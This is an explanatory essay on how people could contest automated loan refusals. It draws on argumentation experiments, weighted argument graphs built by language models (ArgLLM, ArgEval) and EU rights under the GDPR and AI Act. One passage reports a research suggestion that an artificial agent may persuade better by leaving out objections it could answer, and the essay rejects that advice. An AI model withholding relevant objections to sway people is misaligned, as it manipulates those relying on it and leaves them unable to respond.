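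In simple reinstatement, C attacks B and B attacks A, and all three kinds of extension accept A. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people also accept A, approaching 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. In one of their illustrations, A is the argument that Mary does not limit her phone use and so has a large bill. B is that she has a speech disorder and so limits her phone use, and C is that she is a singer and so has no speech disorder. Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

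The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply, so the reply only partly restored A's rating. If reviewers at the bank behave the same way, they will still be somewhat suspicious after the employer has fully explained the payroll entry, whereas in Dung's theory the entry stops counting once it is explained.

The recovery may be incomplete because the reply left people half believing the objection, which is a good reason not to return to their original confidence. In a separate check with 18 people, the reply lowered confidence in the objection only from 5.1 to 4.1, on a scale where 4 means "as false as true".

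In a second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared simple with floating reinstatement and detected no difference. They took this as evidence for preferred semantics, since grounded semantics would not have restored the argument in the floating case.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the simple version online. They recruited 390 people across three variants and analysed the 309 who finished. In the closest replication, ratings fell from 5.61 for the argument alone to 5.21 after the objection and reply. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection makes people stop suppressing doubts of their own. If so, showing all the arguments at once should have reduced the effect, but the rating in that variant was about the same, at 5.12.

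Another explanation is that participants saw different attacks from the ones the researchers intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, had students and experts judge the attacks in the Dubai materials. Students judged the attacks intended as one-way to be one-way only 17% of the time, and experts only 44%. If B and C attack each other, A no longer belongs to every preferred extension, so the theory would predict a lower rating.

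They then wrote clearer arguments and gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg. Each student judged a set alone, discussed it in a group of three to five, and judged it again. Majorities agreed with the theory on simple reinstatement. In the floating case, when the arguments cited scientific publications, preferred semantics correctly predicted every final judgment on the two arguments where it differs from grounded semantics. When they cited news reports, it predicted 67.5% correctly. One of the news arguments concluded that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and some students may have rejected it because they did not believe it. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) also found that people's own knowledge affects their decisions, although participants in such experiments are supposed to use only the text.

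*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller analysis of the same students, including the diagrams they drew. The students drew 64% of the intended attacks when working alone and 80% after the discussion. An applicant who works with an adviser on her dispute might likewise notice attacks she would have missed by herself.

The study also compared both semantics with a third, CF2. When arguments attack one another in a circle, CF2 picks the largest conflict-free sets within the circle, without requiring them to defend themselves, and then follows the attacks outwards. It therefore leaves fewer arguments undecided. CF2 predicted the students' judgments best, but its advantage over preferred semantics comes from a single set of arguments that 25 of them read.

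In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked students to judge arguments about an invented treasure island whose inhabitants accuse one another of lying, so that outside knowledge would not help them. Sixty-one students judged 60 arguments in twelve frameworks, with each student seeing half of the frameworks. The table gives the percentage of final judgments that each semantics predicted correctly. Guessing would achieve 33%.

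| Study | Students | Frameworks | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume and colleagues (2022) | 130 | 3 | 49.2% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Cramer and Guillaume (2019) | 61 | 12 | 75.0% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Grounded semantics did far better on the island, probably because the task was harder. Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" whenever in doubt would match it most of the time. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 gave no coherent answer that differed from grounded semantics. For the other 27, CF2 was the best predictor, at 79.8%.

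An overworked reviewer may take the same shortcut to save effort. If the applicant bears the burden of proof, "undecided" means that the refusal stands, so the shortcut puts her at a disadvantage.

CF2 matched people's judgments poorly on one framework, which contained a circle of six arguments. *SCF2* (2019) presents a semantics intended to fit human judgments better, and reports that 60% of the 27 students agreed with it on that framework. This is weak evidence for the new semantics, because the same data had already revealed the problem with CF2. A semantics that fits people's judgments can also fail formal requirements. Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 violates the closure postulate when combined with ASPIC+, so a program could accept that the applicant was on parental leave without accepting that she was an employee.

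### What to tell someone whose appeal failed

If the applicant loses under grounded semantics but her friends all think she should have won, their opinion does not show that the calculation was wrong. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probability, but this is generally not held against probability theory. They doubt that experiments alone can settle how people *should* argue. But one of them, Henry Prakken, has argued that a standard of reasoning should at least use terms natural to people and not be too hard to follow.

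That is a sensible requirement for an appeal, because she can challenge the result only if she can see which step she disagrees with. She may think that the letter attacks the payroll but not the reverse, while the bank recorded each as attacking the other. Or she may object to bearing the burden of proof. The two objections need different replies, and the bank should not treat either as a failure to understand logic.

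The bank should also say whether her argument was *rejected* or *undecided*. In the deadlock between the letter and the payroll, the grounded extension is empty. Rahwan and colleagues count every argument outside the grounded extension as rejected. Cramer and Guillaume count an argument as rejected only if an accepted argument attacks it, so under their definition (b) is undecided. If the bank wrote "we rejected your claim that you were on parental leave", it would suggest that it had disproved the claim, when it had only failed to settle the matter.

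Reporting the preferred extensions can mislead her too. *Enumerating Preferred Extensions* (2018) found in experiments that people interpret multiple preferred extensions using much the same rules of thumb they use for probabilities. If the bank tells her that one of two extensions supports her, she may conclude that she had a 50% chance of being right. But the number of extensions depends on the pattern of attacks, not on how likely she was to have been on leave.

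A diagram might help the applicant. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* compared 96 people, some of whom read arguments only as text while others also saw a graph. Seeing the graph brought people's judgments closer to several formal principles. But this doesn't show that people can find a mistake in the graph, which is what the applicant needs to do. A tidy diagram could also make people less likely to question a missing arrow.

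Rahwan and colleagues found that people's confidence in a conclusion never fully recovers from an objection, even after the objection is answered. They suggest that an artificial agent may therefore be more persuasive if it avoids raising objections that it could answer. A bank should ignore this advice, because following it would mean sending the applicant the argument for refusal without mentioning the payroll dispute, which would leave her with nothing to respond to.

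It would be more useful to tell her what could still change the outcome. If she obtained a tax record showing that the payroll entry was wrong, and nothing attacked that record, the grounded extension would contain the tax record, her employer's letter and (b). The refusal would then fail under every policy in the earlier table. Software can find where new evidence would change the outcome by adding a hypothetical attacker to each argument in turn and recalculating. The bank could then put the result in its letter to her: "We would reverse this decision if you sent us independent evidence that the payroll is wrong."

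## Weighted argument graphs that users can correct

Arguments have no weights in Dung's frameworks, so an employer's signed letter counts the same as a rumour. A weighted argument graph gives each argument a number for its strength and lets arguments support as well as attack one another. In several recent systems, a language model assigns these numbers.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, call their version an argumentative language model, or ArgLLM. It checks a claim in three steps:

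1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven in all, counting the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

The third step uses a formula rather than the language model, so the same graph always gives the same verdict. A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the formula recalculates the result. Freedman and colleagues built the system to check facts, but the calculation works equally well for the claim that a loan should be refused.

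### Computing the strength of a refusal

The formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines the strengths of the supporters, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, into a single number:

S = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₘ)

The same calculation for the attackers gives A. If there are no supporters or no attackers, the corresponding number is 0. The claim's base score, *b*, then moves up or down:

- If S is greater than A, the strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(S − A).
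- If A is greater than S, the strength is *b* − *b*(A − S).
- If they are equal, the strength is *b*.

Suppose "refuse the loan" has a base score of 0.5. The argument that the applicant's career breaks suggest an unstable income supports it with a score of 0.8, and the argument that she has repaid her earlier loans attacks it with a score of 0.6. The refusal's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60, so it stands. She objects that the breaks were parental leave, which is weak evidence about her income, and lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.5. The refusal's strength is now 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.45, so it fails.

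Lowering a score leaves no record of why she did it. She could instead add her parental leave as an argument that attacks the supporting argument. If the new argument had a score of 0.9, it would reduce the supporting argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08.

| Graph | S | A | Strength | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Stands |
| Supporter lowered to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Fails |
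| Parental leave added at 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Fails |
| Parental leave added at 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Stands |
| Supporter lowered to 0.5, refusal starts at 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | Stands |

Her new argument needs a score of at least 0.25 to defeat the refusal, so whoever scores it decides the outcome. If the language model that generated the argument for the refusal also scores her reply, the bank's system is evaluating a challenge to its own argument.

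The claim's base score acts as a burden of proof. The refusal stands only if its final strength is above 0.5, so with a base score of 0.5 it fails when attackers and supporters are tied. If the claim were "grant the loan" instead, a tie would mean no loan. With a base score of 0.7, the refusal fails only if the attackers outweigh the supporters by at least about 0.29. A bank could set this score for every applicant without mentioning it in its letters.

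The choice of formula can also change the outcome. An alternative called quadratic energy adds up the strengths on each side. If the supporter at 0.8 faces two attackers at 0.5 each, DF-QuAD combines the attackers into 0.75, so the refusal stands, at 0.525. Quadratic energy adds them to get 1.0, so the refusal fails, at about 0.48.

### What the proofs guarantee

A chatbot responds unpredictably to objections, so Freedman and colleagues defined two properties to provide a firmer guarantee. Both depend on whether an argument works for or against the claim, which they determine by counting the attacks on the path between it and the claim. The argument works for the claim if the number is even and against it if the number is odd. The parental leave argument attacks an argument that supports the refusal, so its path contains one attack and it works against the refusal.

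- *Base score contestability:* raising the base score of an argument against the claim never makes the claim stronger, and raising the score of an argument for it never makes it weaker.
- *Argument relation contestability:* the same holds for adding an argument on either side.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. The applicant can therefore be sure that a correction in her favour will never count against her.

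A correction may have no effect, though. If the model gives any supporter of the refusal a score of 1.0, S stays at 1 however much the user lowers the other supporters' scores. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the properties, which requires the result to change, but the change may still be too small to cross the threshold.

The proofs also assume that each argument reaches the claim by only one path, but a single fact can count both for and against a decision. For example, the applicant started a new job after her leave, which shows that she has an income but also that she has not been in the job for long. In an ArgLLM graph, she would have to enter this fact twice, once on each side.

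The properties also don't depend on whether a correction is true. An invented inheritance at 0.9 would weaken the refusal as reliably as a real letter from her employer.

### Accuracy against ordinary prompting

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true: common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). They compared the system with asking the model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows their average results for seven models and, separately, the results for GPT-4o, which they tested only on the medical claims. Both ArgLLM versions shown use one supporter and one attacker.

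| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, model scores the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% | 83% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 74% |

They call the accuracy comparable to chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the version in which the model also scores the claim itself, which trails by at most four points on average. But that score, which partly determines the verdict, is the model's opinion of the claim before it considers any arguments, and the graph contains no reason for it. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy is 7 to 11 points below chain-of-thought prompting. A bank would have to choose between the more accurate version and the one whose reasons the applicant can fully inspect.

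These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would score much higher. The gap between the two ArgLLM versions may also have changed, because it depends on how well a model writes and scores arguments.

### Working back from the wanted result

With only two arguments, the applicant can see which number to dispute. In a larger graph, she would need help finding the numbers that matter. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, start from the strength a user wants and work out how to change the weights on the attacks and supports to reach it. These weights also run from 0 to 1, and the base scores stay the same. The formula multiplies each argument's strength by the weight of its attack or support before combining it with the others.

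Weights let a user dispute how well an argument supports a claim separately from whether the argument is true. An ArgLLM combines these objections because it is prompted to score both with a single number. The applicant agrees that she took career breaks, so the argument's base score can stay high. Her objection concerns the weight, because she disputes how much the breaks reveal about her income.

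Suppose both links in the loan graph start at a weight of 1. Cutting the support's weight by 0.1 lowers the refusal's strength by 0.04, while cutting the attack's weight by 0.1 raises that strength by 0.03. She could bring the strength down to 0.45 by lowering only the support's weight, to 0.625. Changing the weights can give the refusal any strength from 0.2 to 0.9, but none outside that range.

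For larger graphs, a program calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats until the result is within 0.01 of the target. It succeeded on every randomly generated graph in the tests, including some with 904 links, in 12.5 seconds or less on average. Yin and colleagues have not yet tried it on real decisions or with users.

Kampik and colleagues look for changes to base scores instead, and prefer the smallest total change. Their method can change the scores only of arguments that someone has marked as changeable. If the bank marked only the argument about repaid loans, the method would raise its base score from 0.6 to 0.8. The search often succeeds on small layered graphs, but a solution may still exist when it fails, so a bank should not tell someone that nothing could change its decision just because the search failed.

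The danger of working backwards in this way is that the programs find numbers that produce the wanted result whether or not it is right. Without any new facts, an applicant could lower the supporter to 0.6 to win, and a loan officer who wanted the refusal to stand could raise it again.

The output is safer to use as a guide to what evidence to look for. If the argument about repaid loans needs to reach 0.8, the applicant could send statements from her earlier lenders. Someone who does not know the required number should then score the argument with the new evidence. Marking some arguments as unchangeable also limits abuse, but the bank could use this to protect the argument about career breaks, the one she most needs to challenge.

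In their position paper on evaluative AI, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that users may manipulate a graph, deliberately or not. They suggest restricting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. In a loan decision, this could mean giving the applicant's word less weight because she has an interest in the outcome, even though she may be the only person who knows why she was away.

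A record of changes would help reviewers spot manipulation. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that keeps rejected arguments and the original text of modified ones. Every argument a reviewer adds gets a base score of 0.85, which prevents anyone from picking a convenient number but gives a guess the same score as a signed letter. The system's formula gives an argument with a base score of 0 a final strength of 0.50 if nothing supports or attacks it, whereas DF-QuAD would leave it at 0.

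### One correction for every later case

A correction to an ArgLLM graph affects one person. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, builds its graphs from policy documents before any case arrives. A language model lists the possible decisions, writes arguments for and against each, scores them and states when each argument applies. When a case arrives, the model only extracts the facts. The program removes the arguments whose conditions the case does not meet, and DF-QuAD calculates final scores for the rest. If a bank added an argument with the condition "the breaks were parental leave", the argument would apply to every later applicant who met that condition.

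The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines and nine treatments, and created 360 hypothetical patients from every combination of five characteristics, such as age and tumour location. An oncologist helped write the rules that determined the correct answers. A score counted as a match if it fell in the right range, for example 0.5 or above for a recommended treatment. The ranges overlap, which makes the test fairly lenient.

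The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, while the same language model working directly from the guidelines matched 86.3%. ArgEval also needed far less computation, because it reused its graphs. But its other versions ranged from 44% to 88%. The worst ones let the model score each treatment in advance, which can fail because a treatment that is good in general can still be wrong for a particular patient. For lending, this is a reason not to let a model decide how plausible a refusal is before it looks at the application.

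Half of the versions used an argument scheme that the researchers developed with an expert. Under the scheme, doctors should recommend a treatment if it brings a net benefit and is at least as good as the alternatives. The scheme's critical questions cover contraindications, evidence in the guidelines and better options. The table compares results for the versions in which every treatment started at 0.5. Depth is the number of argument layers below the treatment.

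| Language model | Depth | Without scheme | With scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 69.1% | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2 | 78.9% | 88.2% |

The scheme helped in two of these comparisons and hurt in the other two, with an average gain of about one point. It helped in all four comparisons where the model scored the treatments in advance, but those versions performed worse overall. One flawed graph affects all 360 patients, so chance differences in how the graphs were written may explain much of the variation. The results give no clear reason to expect critical questions to make a graph more accurate.

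The evidence for correcting graphs is more encouraging. The researchers chose a version of ArgEval that matched 80.1% of the labels and looked at one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments, high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. For the surgery, the arguments were right, but the model had failed to classify a tumour in the thalamus as meeting the conditions for avoiding an operation, so they clarified two descriptions that it used to extract facts. After these changes, ArgEval matched 87.8% of the labels across all patients.

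That is a large gain from one case, but the test conditions made it easier to achieve. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the same correction could improve 120 cases. The people making the changes also knew the correct answers and how the system worked. An applicant would know neither, and a mistaken correction would affect just as many later cases. A bank should therefore rerun a sample of past decisions before adopting any change to a shared graph.

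### Where the scores come from

Freedman and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful explanations, and Yin and colleagues say that explanations taken from such graphs are faithful by definition. They are faithful to the calculation, because the arguments and scores fully determine the verdict. No one can claim this of the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

But the refusal also depends on which arguments and scores the model chose, and the graph does not explain those choices. If the applicant's postcode influenced the score of 0.8 for "career breaks suggest an unstable income", the graph would show the score but not the postcode's influence on it.

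An auditor is more likely to find the postcode's influence in a graph than in ordinary text. She can submit the application many times with different postcodes and compare every score. If the supporter's average score drops from 0.80 to 0.55 while the others stay the same, she knows which judgement the postcode affects.

ArgEval narrows the gap because its scores are set before anyone applies, so an applicant's postcode cannot change them. The postcode can affect the decision only if an argument has a condition about postcodes or the model extracts a fact wrongly. The applicant could check the extracted facts herself, since "parental leave: no" is much easier to dispute than "0.8".

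Neither design helps if the bank's real decision comes from a separate scoring model, because the graph would then be only an after-the-fact explanation.

Researchers who have recently proposed argument-based decision support partly concede the problem. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model write the arguments, each linked to its source, and a separate program evaluate them. In their example, a doctor adds that a patient should not take a certain drug, and the program withdraws its recommendation. The links would let a user spot an invented policy clause, but not verify the 0.8 given to career breaks, because no clause in the bank's policy sets that number. Yin and colleagues admit that their proposal assumes someone has already built the graph correctly, and they call the reliable extraction of arguments a core bottleneck.

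They also say that small changes in the scores should not reorder the options much, and that it is unclear whether existing formulas ensure this. A threshold makes the problem worse. In the loan graph, lowering a supporter's score from 0.61 to 0.59 is enough to overturn the refusal. The bank could have the model score each graph 20 times and send the application to a person if the verdict changes between runs.

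### Scores from counting decisions

An auditor who can calculate the scores from past decisions does not need a language model to produce them. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) compares an individual with the most similar people in a dataset. If the system approves members of a protected group less often than the others, this supports the claim that it is biased against them. That claim starts with a score of 0, so the system counts as fair until someone finds evidence of bias.

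Suppose that among the 50 applicants most like the parental-leave applicant, the bank approved 80% of those who had not taken leave and 50% of those who had. The first rate supports the argument that parents are at a disadvantage, and the second attacks it. DF-QuAD sets the argument's strength to the difference between the two rates, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Three critical questions can then weaken this argument. Is the group of similar people large enough? Did the auditor leave out people who should be in it? Does it include enough people both inside and outside the protected group? Each question becomes an attacker with a score calculated from the data, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is satisfactory. If the auditor wants at least 100 people, a group of 50 gives the first question a score of 0.5. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the argument's strength falls to 0.05.

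Ayoobi and colleagues built three classifiers with known biases. Their method identified every case correctly when they combined groups of 50, 100 and 200 similar people. An earlier argumentation-based method missed every case of a bias against black women because it examined race and sex separately. They also trained a model on COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending. Among the 1,000 people they checked, their method found 77 cases of bias against African-Americans, and the earlier method found 2. This fits other research on the dataset, but the true number of biased cases is unknown.

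Even if the bank's records showed who had taken parental leave, the choice of similar people could hide the problem. If the similar people all have career breaks too, the bank will have refused nearly all of them, whatever the reason for the breaks, and the two approval rates will look the same. The auditor would have to leave career breaks out when deciding who is similar, and compare the results.

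### What users would have to do

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns ArgLLMs into a public website. A user types a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees the arguments as boxes in a tree. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. The user can also upload documents or object in a chat window, and the system turns the objection into an argument.

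Dejl and colleagues limit the automatically generated tree to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading people. At the widest setting, however, the tree still has 73 boxes, because each argument above the bottom layer has four supporters and four attackers. They report no user test. Freedman and colleagues were still planning human evaluations when they published, and the ArgEval paper suggests user studies as future work. Vasileiou and colleagues list what such studies should measure, including whether people can find and correct mistakes, whether checking the arguments takes longer than deciding without them, and how much mental effort the checking takes.

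The sliders should be tested separately, because people may disagree about what a score means. For example, two applicants could have the same record, graph and parental leave. One might lower the supporter's score from 0.8 to 0.65 and still be refused, with the refusal at 0.525, while the other lowers it to 0.5 and gets the loan. Until a study shows that people use the numbers consistently, a bank should let applicants add arguments and evidence but have trained reviewers set the scores on a published scale.

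## From a successful challenge to a changed decision

Even if the applicant's argument about parental leave survives every reply and the bank's own software reports that the refusal no longer stands, she gets no loan until someone at the bank accepts the result and approves her application. Someone there also has to decide whether to amend the rule for later applicants. An argumentation semantics can't oblige anyone to take these steps, so the obligation has to come from an appeal procedure that binds the bank, from the law or from outside pressure.

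### An appeal that ends in an obligation

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose an appeal whose outcome creates a duty for the institution. A representative answers for the algorithm, and the affected person, whom they call the beneficiary, disputes its decision. The two take turns, starting with the representative, and use three kinds of argument:

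- A *supposition* states a conclusion without evidence, such as "your loan should be rejected". The other side can dispute it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking why.
- An *association* ties a conclusion to premises. The other side can give a stronger argument for a conflicting conclusion, or dispute a premise, since each premise starts out as a mere supposition.
- A *perception* rests on a fact in the system's input, such as the age on an identity card. The other side can dispute it if the input is wrong or the system misread it.

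Suppositions are generally the weakest and perceptions the strongest. In the loan case, the bank would suppose that it should refuse the applicant, and she would suppose that it should not. The bank would then cite its continuity rule. She would dispute the premise that her employment was not continuous, and the bank would point to the breaks in her record. She would answer that they were parental leave, which does not interrupt employment. Each turn reverses the result, as in the Dung framework for her loan, until one side has no strong enough reply and loses.

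Dignum and colleagues would map the possible dialogues as a tree and attach obligations and permissions to the end of each branch. For example, if the bank has no answer about parental leave, it might be obliged to reassess her application without counting the breaks. But they leave for future work the details of how a successful appeal would create such obligations. They also leave it to audits to change the algorithm as a whole, so her successful appeal would not by itself help other parents who apply later.

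The procedure is a proposal, and the work reports no trial with people appealing real decisions. It is unclear where the applicant's letter from her employer fits. Perceptions rest on the data the system used, which come from the bank's accurate but incomplete file. Her letter contains a new fact, so someone would have to rule that it deserves as much weight as the bank's record. The procedure also requires stamina, because a bank can generate replies automatically, while a person with a job and a small child may miss a deadline and lose a good case.

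The institution also influences which arguments count. Dignum and colleagues list seven possible grounds for a challenge, including factual errors, unfairness and inconsistency with similar cases. One of them, a "misplaced counts-as", fits the applicant's case exactly, because the bank counted parental leave as an interruption of employment. However, they say automatic or computer-aided arbitration would require the institution to set a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence. A bank could leave the applicant's ground off its list. They suggest people could contest the list too, but that would help her only if someone outside the bank heard the complaint.

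### What European law lets her demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by another law. When an institution relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to human intervention and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

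A fully automated loan refusal could fall under the contract exception, so the applicant would have these rights. If a loan officer had genuinely weighed the score before refusing her, the decision would not be solely automated and Article 22(3) would not apply. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes two limits on avoiding Article 22(3) through human review. European regulators do not accept a token review, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

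The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little beyond the claim that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the company sent her suggested that she was creditworthy.

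The EU court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the result the company had given her, the company had to explain the difference. She also had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court also held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it.

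Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims this must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An auditor working for that regulator could then test the reasons even if the person could not.

The table applies these rights to the questions the applicant would want to ask after an automated refusal.

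| Her question | What the GDPR gives her |
|---|---|
| Is my record correct? | A copy of her data, and correction of any errors |
| Did the breaks count against me? | An explanation of which data the bank used and how |
| Would I have got the loan without them? | Possibly an answer, since the court allows this form of explanation but does not insist on it |
| Does another rule exempt parental leave? | A chance to put the point to a human reviewer |
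| Is the continuity rule lawful? | The same chance, and a complaint to a regulator or court |

She gets more help with finding a mistake than with proving that it matters. Answering the last two questions requires a justification, but the judgment is about explanation. Even the explanation could mislead her. The court accepts counterfactuals as a possible form of explanation and, as Huang and Grote warned, the bank could choose to disclose a harmless one.

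Article 12 of the GDPR requires the bank to tell her what it has done about her request, normally within one month, though it can extend this by two more. If the bank takes no action, it must give reasons. But it does not have to answer her arguments one by one, and Dignum and colleagues point out that the regulation does not set an exact procedure for contesting a decision. A reviewer could read her letter, reply that the refusal was consistent with bank policy, and never consider whether the policy covers parental leave.

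Enforcement can also take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough. The EU judgment came more than five years later. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied it in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. This helps later applicants, but the process is very slow for someone who wants a phone contract.

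The case also shows that the company refusing someone may not know why. The phone operator turned CK down, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes this as a common problem in the EU, where the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. If the applicant's bank buys its scores, it should secure a contractual right to see the supplier's reasons for them before it refuses anyone.

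### Rules that are still changing

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's credit. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also applies when a human makes the final decision, so the bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. But Article 86 does not oblige the bank to hear her objection or reconsider.

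She may also have to wait for this right. It depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for that category. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed a revision that would have weakened Article 22, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft of the member states' position had dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that three-way negotiations on the final text come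 next. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22, and since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place.

Colorado is writing rules to implement its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, summarises a comment filed on the draft rules of 6 October 2026. In Thornhill's example, an employer that tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer said its records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew.

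Those are close to the critical questions for an argument from a rule, which suggests that Thornhill's standard would supply the reasons needed for such questions. Thornhill also asks for reviewers with the authority to change the outcome, protection from avoidable harm during the review, and records of what the human decision-maker considered. These records would show whether anyone read the letter about parental leave. Some of these safeguards go beyond what the statute requires, and Thornhill does not claim that Colorado has adopted them.

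### What the Uber fine changed

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could remove them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

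Uber has appealed. It told Sterling that its policies include human review and chances to dispute a suspension, and that it never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has stopped the violations, so the complaint has probably improved things for current drivers. But CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, dates the complaint to 2020, and some of the incidents happened in 2018. The authority's ruling on how Uber made its decisions also does not settle whether a particular driver had cheated. A driver whom the software wrongly accused of taking a detour to raise the fare still needs a person to look at the route. The fine does not replace lost earnings, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group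 that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### How institutions resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports, official statements, regulators' findings and court documents to study 43 real challenges to AI systems. It identifies six ways institutions push back. For each one, the table adds an example of what the applicant's bank might say.

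| Tactic | Real case | From the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | "Our supplier calculates the scores." |
| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost many | "Most parents get their loans." |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to use its internal procedures before going to court | "Complete our complaints process first." |
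| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm "robust" | "The model is more objective than our staff." |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret | "We can't discuss the model." |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine | "We are reviewing our policy." |

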